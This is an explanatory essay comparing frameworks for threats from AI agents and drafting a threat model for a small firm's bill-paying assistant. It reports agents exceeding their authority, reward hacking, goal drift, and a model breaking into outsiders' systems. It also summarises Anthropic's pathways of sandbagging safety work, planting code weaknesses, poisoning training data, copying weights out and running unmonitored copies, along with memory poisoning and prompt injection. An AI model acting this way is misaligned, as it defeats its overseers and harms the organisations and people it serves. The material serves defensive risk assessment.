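OWASP puts that case under rogue agents, together with agents that an attacker has compromised. Cisco's 2026 framework separates the two by adding a class, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for agents that go wrong without an outside instruction. The class covers excessive agency (acting beyond the authority given), goal drift and reward hacking. Cisco counts the Replit deletion as excessive agency, and the attack on Hugging Face as both excessive agency and reward hacking. This division is more useful to the firm, because a filter for hostile text can't prevent either failure.

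Cisco also has rules for borderline cases. Reviewers judge the whole run rather than one message, and an agent doesn't get credit for correcting itself if a user had to step in. Restoring everything afterwards may remove the label for a harmful outcome, but reviewers still record the unauthorised act. By that rule, the firm should record a payment the assistant wasn't allowed to make, even if the bank returns the money.

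The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers both kinds of danger, grouping them as risks of privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. NIST's request for information also covers both, but it is a set of questions rather than guidance.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) treats the model itself as the main source of danger. It assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in their work. The threat is that a model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The harm can be a side effect of the model's misconduct, so the analysis doesn't depend on showing that the model intended the harm.

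Anthropic examines six ways this could happen. A model could do slightly substandard work across much of the company's safety research, or sabotage a few important experiments. It could leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison the data used to train them. It could copy its weights to an outside server and keep running there, or start an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

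None of the six pathways is an attack on an outside company during a test. Yet an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken into outsiders' systems in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic had correctly noted that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get round technical obstacles. It also acknowledged that other pathways existed, but expected the same risk factors and safeguards to apply to them. The incidents show that a developer can identify a dangerous tendency and still overlook a setting where it will do damage.

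### Changes over time and groups of agents

OWASP and ATLAS include poisoned memory or context, and Cisco counts an agent gradually abandoning its limits during a long session as goal drift. These entries describe how an agent can change, but a threat model also needs to specify when somebody will re-examine it.

The Australian guidance illustrates the problem with a fictional agent that handles purchasing. The organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and can change contracts and approve payments. The access was too broad from the start, but the original review could not have recorded the other agents' reliance on the purchasing agent, because that developed later.

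OWASP has separate categories for forged messages and cascading failures in groups of agents. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a broader method called MAESTRO. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. The team looks for threats within each layer and threats that cross layers.

Anthropic considered whether a harmful plan could spread between copies of Mythos Preview. It argued that if important information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody at the company would probably come across it. The July incident at OpenAI partly tests this argument, because many more than hundreds of agents shared information before anybody discovered the attack. The test is only partial because Anthropic assumed monitoring like its own, which OpenAI's evaluation lacked. But OpenAI did have an early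 warning in May, and it didn't reach the people who needed it, so a threat model should name who receives a warning and who must act on it.

Researchers have also tested groups of agents less often than single agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. It then closely examined 22 studies that had carried out attacks and released code, data or other materials. Sixteen of these tested single agents, and only seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks it examined also used single agents. Attacks that last across sessions, failures of human oversight and faults in the wider system received less attention.

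The review left out studies without public materials, so it doesn't prove that the whole field has these gaps. Most of the benchmarks came from the same 22 studies, so the two counts are not independent. Even so, a firm that adds a second assistant should expect less evidence about the pair than about either one alone.

Results for one arrangement of agents may not apply to another, or even to a different threat in the same arrangement. Baek and colleagues describe one study in which agents that passed messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable to tampering, and another in which chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private information.

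### How likely is each danger?

Neither OWASP's launch post nor Sotiropoulos's slides estimate how often any of the ten risks occurs. ATLAS comes slightly closer by grading the evidence for each technique. For instance, "feasible" means the technique has worked in research. But a technique with strong evidence can still be rare.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a scale of lost control that goes up to Level 5. The scale measures severity, not probability. The institute also identifies three conditions that all the incidents shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents live, and the agents could reach the internet. A firm can check for these conditions, so they are more useful to it than the level.

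The allied agencies give no probabilities either, but they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. An assistant that pays bills and reads private mail would probably not qualify. The firm can reasonably decide to use one anyway, but it should record in its threat model that it is departing from this advice, and why.

MAESTRO has the team rate the likelihood and impact of each threat. Anthropic's report shows one way to think about likelihood when the agent itself is the danger:

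chance of harm = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

Anthropic assesses the first factor from the model's behaviour in training, tests and internal use, and the second from its monitoring and security. For each pathway, it then rates the reasons for thinking that harm is unlikely. It rates them all as moderate or weak, so the conclusion depends on several imperfect protections working together. It estimates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", although it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far.

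A new model can try to get round its limits less often than the old one and still cause more harm. Suppose the office assistant does 10,000 jobs a year and tries to get round a limit in one job out of 2,000, which makes five attempts a year. If the limits stop 90% of them, the firm can expect an average of 0.5 successful attempts a year. A new model tries half as often but is better at finding ways round obstacles, so the same limits stop only 70% of its attempts. The firm can now expect an average of 0.75 successful attempts a year.

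The table compares the frameworks on the main points.

| Framework | Outside attackers | The agent as a source of harm | Change over time | Groups of agents | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | In most categories | Part of "rogue agents" | Memory poisoning and drift | Two categories | No rates at launch |
| MITRE ATLAS | Whole subject | Outside its main purpose | Context poisoning | No tactic of its own | Grades the evidence |
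| Cisco | Goal hijacking and other classes | A separate class | Drift during long sessions | Notes that failures can combine | No rates |
| MAESTRO | In every layer | Includes misaligned goals | Continuous monitoring | A separate layer | The team rates each threat |
| Australian Signals Directorate | In all groups of risk | Behaviour risks | Outdated permissions | Structural risks | No rates; advises low-risk uses |
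| Anthropic | Deliberate misuse excluded | Whole subject | New analysis for important training runs | Spread between copies | A judgement in words |

### Are the categories good enough?

OWASP's categories overlap so much that two of its own examples would fit at least as well in each other's category. It lists the GitHub attack as a supply chain problem, but nobody had tampered with GitHub's server. The hostile instructions were in an ordinary message that the agent read. It lists Amazon Q under tool misuse, although the instructions reached users through a compromised update.

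The list also mixes causes with outcomes. Memory poisoning is a way to attack an agent, while a cascading failure is how damage spreads. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a false memory leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment has passed its checks, and an employee approves the payment. The example appears under human-agent trust exploitation, but the cause is memory poisoning and the result is a fraudulent payment. Anyone counting incidents by category could count this one two or three times.

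Baek and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling each threat in four ways: by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property that fails, and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. The false memory would get one label for the memory it corrupted and another for the boundary it crossed. This is better for research, but a firm of thirty people is unlikely to do it for 32 families of threats.

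Defenders of these lists can reply that the lists are checklists for people with systems to protect. OWASP (2025) calls its Top 10 "a clear starting point", and Cisco recommends its new class as a checklist for design and evaluation. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, adds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a "checkbox exercise".

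This is a good defence of the overlaps. If two categories lead a team to the same weakness, the team wastes a few minutes, whereas a missing category could leave the weakness in place. The defence doesn't answer the complaint about likelihood, because a team with a limited budget has to decide which of ten dangers to address first. The firm should use the lists to find threats and then make its own estimates of how likely they are.

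### A threat model for the office assistant

The version below combines the published categories with limits that suit this firm. It assumes the assistant has the narrow payment tool, which accepts only the number of an approved invoice.

| Part | In the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | The firm's money; private mail and files; supplier records; the assistant's notes; other people's systems that it could reach |
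| Sources of danger | Strangers and dishonest suppliers; staff who ask for more than they are allowed; vendors whose tools or updates are compromised; the assistant's own errors, shortcuts and overreach |
| Entry points | Mail and attachments; shared files; tool descriptions and results; saved notes and skills; staff requests; messages from other agents |
| Assumptions | The accounting system has the right bank details; the harness correctly identifies who is asking; the assistant can't change its own permissions; a named person reads the alerts each working day |
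| Limits | Payments only for approved invoices, with a cap at the bank; a one-day delay for new accounts; connections only to the mail server, accounting system and bank; credentials that expire; a weekly payment list for the manager to approve |
| Events that require a new review | A new tool, permission or type of task; a new model or harness; a new memory store; a second agent; a changed tool description; a limit switched off, even for a test; an incident or near miss |

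The firm can test its threat model by following one threat through it. A thief emails false bank details for a supplier, and the assistant saves them in its notes. When the next invoice arrives, the payment tool takes the account number from the accounting system, so the false note can't redirect the money. This safeguard works as long as the assistant can't edit supplier records.

Six months later, somebody gives the assistant a tool for updating those records. The payment tool hasn't changed, but the thief's note can now lead the assistant to change the bank details in the accounting system, which the payment tool then uses. A review of the new tool by itself might find nothing wrong, so the reviewer has to recheck the assumption that the accounting system has the right bank details.

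To decide what to fix first, the firm can multiply how often it expects each problem to happen by what it would cost. Suppose it receives 40 fake invoices a year, one in 50 gets through, and the average loss is £3,000. The expected loss is £2,400 a year. If a leak of the payroll file would cost £200,000 and is likely once in 50 years, its expected loss is £4,000 a year. The leak should come first, even though it may never happen. If a leak is likely only once in 100 years, the order reverses. The estimates are rough, but writing them down shows which ones the decision depends on.

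Near misses can improve these estimates. Baek and colleagues distinguish between attacks that change what a model writes, those that change what an agent plans or does, and those that cause a verified change in an outside system. If the assistant tries to pay a thief and the payment tool refuses, the attack has reached the second stage but not the third. The firm loses no money, but it learns that the model failed and that only the payment tool prevented the loss.

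Some of the events in the last row, such as a vendor's change of model, may happen without the firm's knowledge, so its contracts should require notice of them. The manager who approves the weekly payments could be responsible for the threat model and have authority to suspend the assistant until a review is finished.
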